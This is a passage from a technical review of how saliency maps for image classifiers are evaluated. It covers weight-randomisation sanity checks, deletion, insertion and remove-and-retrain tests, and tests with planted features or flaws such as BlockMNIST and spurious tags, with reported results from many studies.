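Binder and colleagues' second objection is that some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is correct, because the cascade randomises the upper layers first. After the first few stages, the lower layers are still trained. If their output doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output of any layer above them, random or not. A faithful map must therefore leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation.

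They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth, randomising the rest, and making maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed visible with five different sets of random weights, while a lake's surface and an area of grass stayed unimportant.

Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a random layer receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. If the stronger group contributes positively to a unit, Binder and colleagues' formula gives a probability of at most about 3% that the weaker group contributes more. With a factor of two instead of ten, the probability is at most about 15%.

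This helps explain the results for gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation, whose scores grow with the activations. It matters less for the plain gradient, which in a ReLU network depends on which units are on but not on how large their activations are.

In networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, maps can also stay similar because information can bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. Because the network had barely changed, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

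These arguments apply most strongly to the early stages of the cascade and to randomising single layers, and less to the final stage, where no trained weights remain. Guided backpropagation's near-identical X-ray maps came from a completely random network, so their similarity cannot be due to remaining trained layers.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the weight test to deal with these problems. They randomised the layers from the bottom up, which stops trained lower layers from passing their features on to the random ones. The original test also scaled each map by its smallest and largest values before comparing maps, but these values vary almost arbitrarily between methods. They cite a proposal to divide each map by the square root of its average squared value instead.

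Their Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") reduces the noise before measuring similarity. For both the trained and the randomised network, it averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, and then compares the two averages.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose considerably, which means the methods did worse. The scores of guided backpropagation and other methods with modified backward passes hardly changed. This supports Binder and colleagues' claim that noise had improved the gradient's scores. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise that averaging can remove accounts for a small part of these gaps.

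Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of a map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. The score is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If 90% of a map's values fall into one bin and 10% into another, its entropy is about 0.33. If randomising the network makes the split even, the entropy rises to about 0.69, and the score is about 1.1. The idea is that a random network has nothing informative to explain, so its map should look more disordered.

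A method that returns pure noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about zero and no longer passes. This fixes the most obvious weakness of the original test but introduces others. A histogram ignores pixel positions, so a map that moved from a dog to the lawn without changing its distribution of values would also score zero. Entropy also can't rise much if a method's maps are already noisy, which may now count against the gradient.

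Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on four combinations of network and data set. No method was consistently best, so the plain gradient has no stable lead under the revised test. The methods also all failed to reach the entropy of a fully random map or to follow the rise in entropy of the network's own output. They conclude that all the methods perform poorly in absolute terms. That conclusion is harsh, because a map and a set of class probabilities are different kinds of object, and there is no clear reason for their entropies to rise together.

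### Object detectors and transformers

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it, so one can ask for a map of the class score or of any side of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They judged 15 detections by six visual criteria, such as whether the map of the random network looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible total was 7:

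| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these scores. The scores depended more on the detector than on the saliency method, which fits Yona and Greenfeld's view that a test result doesn't depend on the method alone. Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomisation and kept the SSIM high.

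The plain gradient was not among the methods tested, but EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and behaves like the gradient. Guided backpropagation's top score on this detector is therefore some evidence that the gradient would pass there too.

The overall result is less clear. Padmanabhan and colleagues first write that all the methods pass the weight test, and later that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. They ran the label test only on versions of SSD trained to find rubbish in sonar images, and no method failed it. One of their criteria for the weight test also counts a change in the range of values in a method's favour, but scaling each map separately removes that change.

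Researchers still use the weight test on newer networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading version to HiT, an image transformer designed to show how much each image patch matters. The maps had low similarity after randomisation, although the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, was higher than the rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot show this. HiT's maps come from its own design, so the result provides no evidence about gradient-norm maps of transformers.

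## Removal tests: does deleting highlighted pixels change the prediction?

A removal test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much the classifier's output changes. This checks whether the map picks out pixels that matter to the prediction, whereas a randomisation test can only show that the map depends on the trained weights.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common version is the deletion test:

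1. Rank the pixels, or small regions of the image, from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value, such as black or the average colour, and record the probability of the class.
3. Continue in equal steps until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed and calculate the area under the curve.

If the map is good, the probability falls early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the regions in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

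Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions of equal size. Map A ranks them head, body, lawn, sky, and map B ranks them lawn, sky, head, body. The probability of "dog" after each step might be:

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.625 |
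| Map A, insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.700 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.375 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area under the curve for that step is 0.25 times the average of the probabilities before and after it. Map A, which does better on both tests, has a deletion area of 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325.

Some papers instead report the average drop from the original score, so higher is better. Others remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should change the score as little as possible if the map is good.

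### Lost evidence or damage?

The main objection to these tests is that blanking out pixels produces an image unlike any the network was trained on. The score may fall because evidence was removed or because the altered image is so unlike the training images, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell these two causes apart.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much damaging images can reduce a network's accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

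### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a map for every image in the training and test sets, using the original network.
2. In every image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each method and level.
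4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set. The lower it is, the more useful information the method's top pixels contained.

They used ResNet-50 and three data sets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, an edge detector. The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, so lower is better:

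| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad with squared derivatives | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The gradient did worse than random at every removal level on all three data sets. On ImageNet, accuracy after removing 90% of pixels was 66.75% for the gradient, 63.53% for random removal and 11.09% for squared SmoothGrad.

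These figures are for the signed gradient, not a gradient-norm map. A signed ranking puts strongly negative derivatives last, so removing the top 90% leaves only those pixels, even though the network is as sensitive to them as to strongly positive ones. A second experiment by Hooker and colleagues, which kept the top pixels and removed the rest, suggests that this ordering affects the results. On Food 101, networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad reached 83.30% accuracy, and those trained on only the bottom 10% reached 83.14%, so both ends of the ranking evidently contained almost all the information needed to classify the images.

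Hooker and colleagues also squared the gradient before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values. This version, which is the one that applies to gradient-norm maps, did slightly better than random. Their formula for SmoothGrad also keeps the sign of each value, whereas Smilkov and colleagues take absolute values after averaging. The poor result for SmoothGrad may therefore not apply to its usual form.

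Removing the signs does not explain most of the advantage of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. They left the explanation to future work. One likely reason is that a network can reconstruct a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but cannot reconstruct a whole missing object.

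An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy. Smoothing the maps from InputIBA, the paper's own method, raised its score to about that of the best methods.

### What retraining measures

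ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the network being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR is therefore more a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a data set. Suppose a network recognises a bird only by its beak, although the feathers would be enough. A faithful map highlights the beak, but a new network trained without beaks learns to use the feathers. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

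Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test uses a new network and that features can be redundant. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network, and that testing several levels of removal can reveal redundancy. This defence is weaker when accuracy does not fall, because the map may be wrong or the new network may have found other evidence.

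Hooker and colleagues compared removal with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used what they considered the worst possible ranking, which removed the other 12 features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began to remove the four informative features. They take this as evidence that retraining is necessary.

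But their formula also adds a shared disturbance to the features, roughly ten times as strong as the signal. The 12 uninformative features are therefore suppressor variables, which the original model can use to cancel the disturbance. Accuracy probably fell without retraining because the original model depended on them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the remaining four features, so ROAR's result was correct about the data but not about the original model.

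### Information in the shape of the gaps

Retraining also lets the new network use the positions of the missing pixels as additional cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test blanks out that side. The new network can then infer the answer from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

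They express this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

information about the class in the altered image = information in the remaining pixel values + information in the shape of the gaps − correction

The correction is the information that the shape of the removed area adds beyond what the altered image already reveals. If every removed pixel is set to a fixed value that can't be confused with the original pixels, the altered image reveals the whole shape. The correction is then zero, and the information in the shape counts fully towards the result.

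Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to see by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Rong and colleagues report that retraining then makes no significant difference to the results, so they skip it, which cuts computation by up to 99%. ROAD also ranked Integrated Gradients and two of its averaged variants in the same order whether it removed the most or the least important pixels first.

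ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, which also answers the objection in *GANMEX*. But filling gaps from their neighbours creates a new difficulty. In a row of pixels with brightness values 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 5, 5, 5, a map might rank the second, fifth and eighth pixels highest. Averaging their neighbours would then restore all three exactly, apart from the noise. If the map instead ranks the three bright pixels highest, the filling replaces them with about 5 and the bright patch disappears. Both tests remove three pixels, but only the second removal could change the prediction.

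Smooth maps therefore have an advantage over scattered ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in its 2026 workshop version, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. Raw gradient maps are among the most scattered, so this bias probably explains part of their poor performance.

### Do removal scores agree with each other?

If removal scores all measured faithfulness, they should agree about which maps are good. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested this on one network that classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It compared a gradient-norm map (using the largest absolute value across the colour channels), gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer), a form of SHAP and an edge detector.

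They scored each map in three ways:

- the average drop in probability while deleting up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, most relevant first
- the same drop with the least relevant pixels first, where a smaller drop is better
- the correlation between a pixel's map value and the drop when only that pixel changes

Deleted pixels were replaced with either the average colour or random colours, and this choice alone changed the ranking of the methods. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, the gradient-norm map was indistinguishable from deep Taylor decomposition with the average colour, but better with random colours. Switching from the average colour to random colours also changed the best method from gradient × input to SHAP.

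The ranking reversed when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input did worst. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information that the network uses. An edge detector can therefore score best on this test even though it ignores the network.

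Tomsett and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the scores across all the test images:

| Scores compared | Gradient-norm map | Range over all five maps |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Single pixels and least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| Random and average colour, most relevant first | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.77 |

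The positive values in the third row are a bad sign, since with a good map, deleting pixels in one order should cause a large drop and deleting them in the other order a small one. For some images, the classifier's score probably falls whichever pixels the test deletes, so the two test scores partly measure how sensitive the classifier is to any deletion in that image.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in this study was 0.48. An average over thousands of images can therefore have a narrow margin of error and still be a poor guide to the best map for the next image. They tested a single small network, and present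 their results as evidence that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### A breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much these choices matter for a transformer that classifies breast scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from a public data set, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The transformer reads each three-dimensional scan as a series of slices. It classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

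The comparison covered seven methods and a random ranking, but not the plain gradient. Two methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only the network's attention weights, so they give the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients, while Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with activations.

The tests deleted or restored patches in steps of 5%. Poolpol and colleagues tried four ways of removing a patch: a black value and a white value, both outside the range found in the scans, the lowest brightness in the scan, and attention masking. Attention masking stops the transformer from using the patch at all, so no replacement value is necessary. The table shows the areas under the deletion curves for the methods that produce a separate map for each class (lower is better):

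| Method | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with black, all the methods did about as well as a random ranking. The random ranking's area fell from 0.512 with attention masking to 0.355 with black, which suggests that black patches disrupted the network wherever they were placed. This is an example of the damage objection in a recent network. Attention masking largely avoids the problem, but it works only for transformers.

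Three other choices affected the order of the methods:

- **Deletion or insertion.** With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on deletion, but Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion, with an area of 0.637 against 0.621.
- **The whole curve or its beginning.** Over the first 30% of deletion, Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead, with 0.110 against 0.117.
- **One class or all classes.** To compare all seven methods fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and it went from joint first to last. Grad-SAM was now best on deletion and HiResCAM on insertion.

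Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the evaluation protocol. Their evidence is strong for black replacement and for averaging over classes, where the differences are large, but weaker for the order of the top two methods, whose 95% confidence intervals overlap in every comparison above. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout remained the two best class-specific methods across all four replacements. The paper also reports two deletion areas for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another. The second value would move GMAR below HiResCAM.

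Deletion and insertion tests also rank methods differently for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) found that masking regions one at a time gave the best deletion results, while a form of Grad-CAM did best on insertion. Insertion tended to favour broader maps, so the researchers did not rank methods by insertion alone.

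### Should a derivative predict a large deletion?

A gradient-norm map can fail a deletion test even when every derivative is correct, because the map shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, while the test measures how much the pixels contribute to the score. A pixel with a large derivative may already be close to the replacement value, so deleting it hardly changes the score. In a deep network, deleting many pixels switches units on and off, which changes the derivatives of the remaining pixels.

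Failing the deletion test is evidence against a map if someone uses the map to claim that the network needs the bright pixels to reach its prediction. If the claim is only that the network's score is sensitive to small changes in those pixels, deletion tests the wrong thing, and changing them slightly would be fairer. The map may fail that test too, since gradients did little better than chance on images in the small-change experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

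In practice, people usually make the stronger claim. For that use, a poor deletion score is a real weakness, provided that the test compares the map with a random ranking and replaces the deleted pixels with values that don't disrupt the prediction by themselves.

### The gradient's current rank

The most recent comparison that includes the plain gradient comes from the 2026 study of search methods by Gu and colleagues. The table gives results for correctly classified ImageNet images on a conventionally trained ResNet-101:

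| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best search method for each test | 0.848 | 0.130 |
| HSIC | 0.625 | 0.227 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| IGOS++ | 0.484 | 0.356 |
| Gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 |

RISE and HSIC estimate importance from the network's outputs for many masked images, and IGOS++ optimises a mask. The gradient came last of ten methods on both the insertion and deletion tests. On the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, it came tenth of eleven on both tests, ahead of only IGOS++ on insertion and only a method labelled IG2 on deletion.

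Six of the methods in each comparison are searches that optimise almost exactly what the insertion test measures, which partly explains their lead over the gradient. Without them, the gradient still ranks last of four on ResNet-101 and fourth of five on CLIP. Gu and colleagues did not include a random ranking in these comparisons, so their results show that other methods find better regions for these tests, but not whether the gradient does better than chance.

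## Tests with a known answer: planted features, planted flaws and expert annotations

Randomisation and removal tests judge a map without knowing which pixels the classifier relies on. Another approach is to arrange the answer in advance:

1. Add a feature to the images, such as a watermark, so that it predicts the label.
2. Train a classifier on the altered images and check that it uses the feature.
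3. Make saliency maps and see whether they highlight the feature.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use a medical example to motivate tests with planted features. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its images and sees many more cancer cases, so the network may learn to use the stamp. Developers who know about the stamp can compare predictions with and without it. They need saliency maps for the artefacts they don't know about, but nobody can check whether the maps reveal those in ordinary data, so researchers plant an artefact and check whether the maps reveal it.

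### Forcing a network to use the planted feature

A network trained on stamped X-rays may still detect cancer from the tumour, and a map that did not highlight the stamp would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by changing the labels before they add the artefact. For two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original image predicts them. They then add the artefact to every image with a positive new label and leave the others unchanged.

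A network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, such a network has practically no chance of reaching 95% accuracy, so a network that does reach it must be using the artefact.

Zhou and colleagues trained 34-layer ResNets to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, using 1,000 training photographs of each species. They planted five kinds of artefact: blurring around the edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark. They scored each map by the share of its total absolute value that fell inside the area where the artefact could appear. For the gradient, they combined the colour channels with the L1 norm.

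With r = 0.5, 70 of the 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. These 70 networks relied almost entirely on the artefact, so the share should have been close to 100%. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% where the artefact covered 40% of the image and a random map would have scored 40%.

This is a strict standard for a noisy map. Suppose the artefact covers 5% of an image and its pixels have derivatives that average ten times those of the other pixels. A viewer would easily notice the bright area, but its share of the map's total would be only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. A low share therefore doesn't show that a person would miss the artefact.

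Another result is less open to this objection. A network must rely more on the artefact as its accuracy rises during training, so the share should rise too. The share rose clearly for SHAP with watermarks, but in most other cases the trend was weak or erratic.

Zhou and colleagues also tried values of r above 0.5, which let a network use both the bird and the artefact. The Shapley axioms, a common standard for dividing credit, require the artefact's share to be at least 1.5 − r for a nearly perfect network, or 70% when r = 0.8. With watermarks, the gradient's shares stayed roughly within the permitted range only for images that contained the watermark. In the other images, the network based its prediction on the watermark's absence, which the maps showed less well. A map can therefore mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer, such as "no cancer".

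### BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, planted a distraction beside the feature that determines the class. Each image in their BlockMNIST data set has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes.

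After training, an 18-layer ResNet and a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the values from the previous layer, both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks evidently chose the class by the digit.

The gradient-norm maps of these networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks. After adversarial training, the maps highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues got the same results with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

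To find the cause, Shah and colleagues made a second data set, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit was always in the upper block. On this set, the maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted only the digit. The researchers call the original problem feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image also highlights places where the deciding feature appears in other images. They considered whether noise left over from the random starting weights could explain poor gradient maps instead, but on four standard data sets the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before and uncorrelated with them.

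### How leakage arises

Shah and colleagues also studied a much simpler version of the task. Each input has ten numbers, all zero except one. That number is in a random position among the first five, and is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class.

Many functions classify these inputs perfectly. Model A adds up the first five numbers. Model B ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5, so that small deviations from zero have no effect:

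score of model B = sum over the first five numbers of [2 × ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − 2 × ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)]

For an input with a 1 in the third position, the models give:

| | Score | Gradient, positions 1 to 5 | Gradient, positions 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | all zero |
| Model B | 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | all zero |

Model A's map correctly leaves out the five positions that never matter, but it doesn't show which of the other five decided this case. Shah and colleagues prove that gradients like Model A's can occur in a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work showed that if training such a network converges, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, one that keeps the two classes as far apart as possible. Shah and colleagues show that at least one such classifier has gradients of equal size at every position where the feature can occur. Their theorem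 doesn't show that training always finds this classifier, but the ordinary networks they trained, with 10,000 hidden units, did give equal weight to all five positions.

Adversarial training made the networks behave like model B, and the two small models suggest why. In the experiment, an attacker could change each number by up to 0.35. Against model A, the attacker can lower the 1 to 0.65 and the four zeros to −0.35. The score becomes 0.65 − 1.4, or −0.75, which reverses the decision. Against model B, the same attack gives a score of 2 × 0.15, or 0.3, so the decision doesn't change. To resist the attack, a model must not respond to small changes in the empty positions, which means its gradient there is zero. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training reduces leakage in image networks.

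### Is leakage a mistake?

For model A, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity. Raising the first number from 0 to 0.1 would raise the score by 0.1, although that number currently contributes nothing. Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which identifies the deciding position. In this model, leakage is just the difference between sensitivity and contribution.

That explanation is not enough for BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also highlighted the block with the pattern. Occlusion measures how the score changes when part of the image is covered, so the score probably did depend on the pattern. Blanking out the pattern left the predicted digit unchanged, but the logit may still have moved. If it did, a map of the logit should give the pattern some importance, and the answer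 key's value of zero was incorrect.

Zhou and colleagues would not count leakage as a mistake, because their test accepts highlights anywhere the planted feature can appear. They argue that a network may legitimately use the absence of a feature from a particular place. In BlockMNIST, the digit can appear in either block, so every map would pass their test. Shah and colleagues' stricter standard better suits someone who wants to find the evidence in a particular image, which is what most people expect a saliency map to show.

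Leakage also doesn't occur in every task of this kind. Yona and Greenfeld used pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. Their published gradient maps highlighted only that photograph, even though its position varied.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) test methods using the relative importance of features, without needing a complete record of what a model uses. They train models in which a feature is known to matter more or less, then compare maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. Some methods were more likely than others to give importance to the wrong features, and Shah and colleagues report that the plain gradient did better than several methods on this test. Zhou and colleagues object that even relative importance can be uncertain. If both an object and its background predict the label,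 a network may use only one of them, and the data set's builder cannot assume which.

### Ordinary photographs

Shah and colleagues also looked for the problem in standard data sets, which have no planted feature. Their test, DiffROAR, is a variant of ROAR. They train one new network on images that keep only the values with the largest derivatives, and another on images that keep only the values with the smallest. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, so a random ranking scores about zero.

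The gradient's results for ordinarily trained networks varied with the task:

- On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the score of a fully connected network was positive at every level of removal.
- On Fashion-MNIST, a similar network scored about the same as a random ranking.
- On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, ResNets had negative scores when less than 40% of the values remained. The values with the smallest derivatives were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

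Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive scores on all four data sets. With 20% of the values kept, three other kinds of image network scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and each scored about 15 after adversarial training.

DiffROAR has the same problems as ROAR, since it tests newly trained networks and lets them use the shape of the masked area. Maps of adversarially trained networks follow the outlines of objects, so the shape of the remaining area may reveal the class. BlockMNIST is better evidence for the same difference between standard and adversarial training, because it does not require retraining on masked images.

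### Planted flaws

Some tests plant a fault that a developer would want to find. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tried several kinds. Gradient maps revealed when a network relied on the background but not when training labels were wrong, and they gave little visible sign that an image came from a different data set.

For the background test, the researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97% of pictures containing only sky or bamboo, so it had learned to use the background. They compared its saliency maps with a mask that gave all importance to the background. The gradient had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.62 with this mask, compared with 0.70 for Integrated Gradients and almost zero for a random map.

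They also used a second mask, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the background without an animal. With this mask, the gradient scored 0.83 and VarGrad scored 0.98, although VarGrad had scored only 0.075 with the first mask. The second mask mainly tests whether a method treats the background the same way with and without the animal, so its scores are weaker evidence that the map is correct.

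Zhou and colleagues also question the first mask, because they found that a network trained on this data set could classify the animals alone as well as the backgrounds alone. When both are present, the correct map may therefore include part of the animal. The experiment still shows that the gradient can reveal reliance on a large, visible background, but 0.62 is not a precise measure of how well it does so.

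For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared the map of each mislabelled image with its map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested, so the maps would not have helped anyone find the wrong labels.

The maps may still have been correct. The network reached 93.2% accuracy on its training set. If that figure was measured against the flipped labels, the network may have learned as few as a third of them. For the rest, it would have predicted the true class, as the other network did, so the two maps should have been similar.

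The third test used pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. The researchers compared gradient maps from a network trained on these pictures with maps from three networks trained on other data, one on handwritten digits, one on birds and dogs, and one on ImageNet. The maps looked moderately alike, with SSIMs of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.57, but their pixel rankings were unrelated, with correlations all within 0.003 of zero. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily miss that a network was processing images unlike its training data.

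### Flaws that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in the background test, a developer may not know what flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and tied one class to a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, the network had to estimate the stage of a child's development, and the tag was a hospital's initials.

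The researchers first checked whether each network used the planted signal. They took images that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the network then assigned to the class tied to that signal. They considered a network dependent on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

The table gives the SSIM results for the gradient with the text tag. The researchers regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high:

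| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network's map and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network's map and a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| The two networks' maps, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| The two networks' maps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the map of a network that depends on the tag resembles the tag. But the map of a normal network resembles it almost as closely, and for dogs even more closely, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the network relied on it. The tag may have changed the normal network's logits slightly without changing its predictions. In that case the highlights would be faithful, but they would still mislead a developer who took them as a warning.

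The last row covers a developer who has only images without the tag. The two networks' maps were only weakly similar, but a developer couldn't rely on this difference to detect a problem. They would have no normal network to compare with, and two separately trained networks can produce different maps simply because gradients are noisy. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't help detect an unknown tag. If the tag always appears in the same place, feature leakage could make the map highlight that place even when it is empty, but the results suggest that any such effect was too weak to be useful.

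None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. A heat map shows where a network is sensitive but not which property of that area matters. If the map highlights the background, the network could be using the background's colour, objects or sharpness.

The paper recommends checking a suspected visible signal by making maps of images that contain it, for the class it is supposed to indicate. The researchers' own check, adding the signal and counting the changed predictions, shows more directly whether the network depends on it. Maps would be most valuable for finding signals that nobody has thought of, but they performed worst on these.

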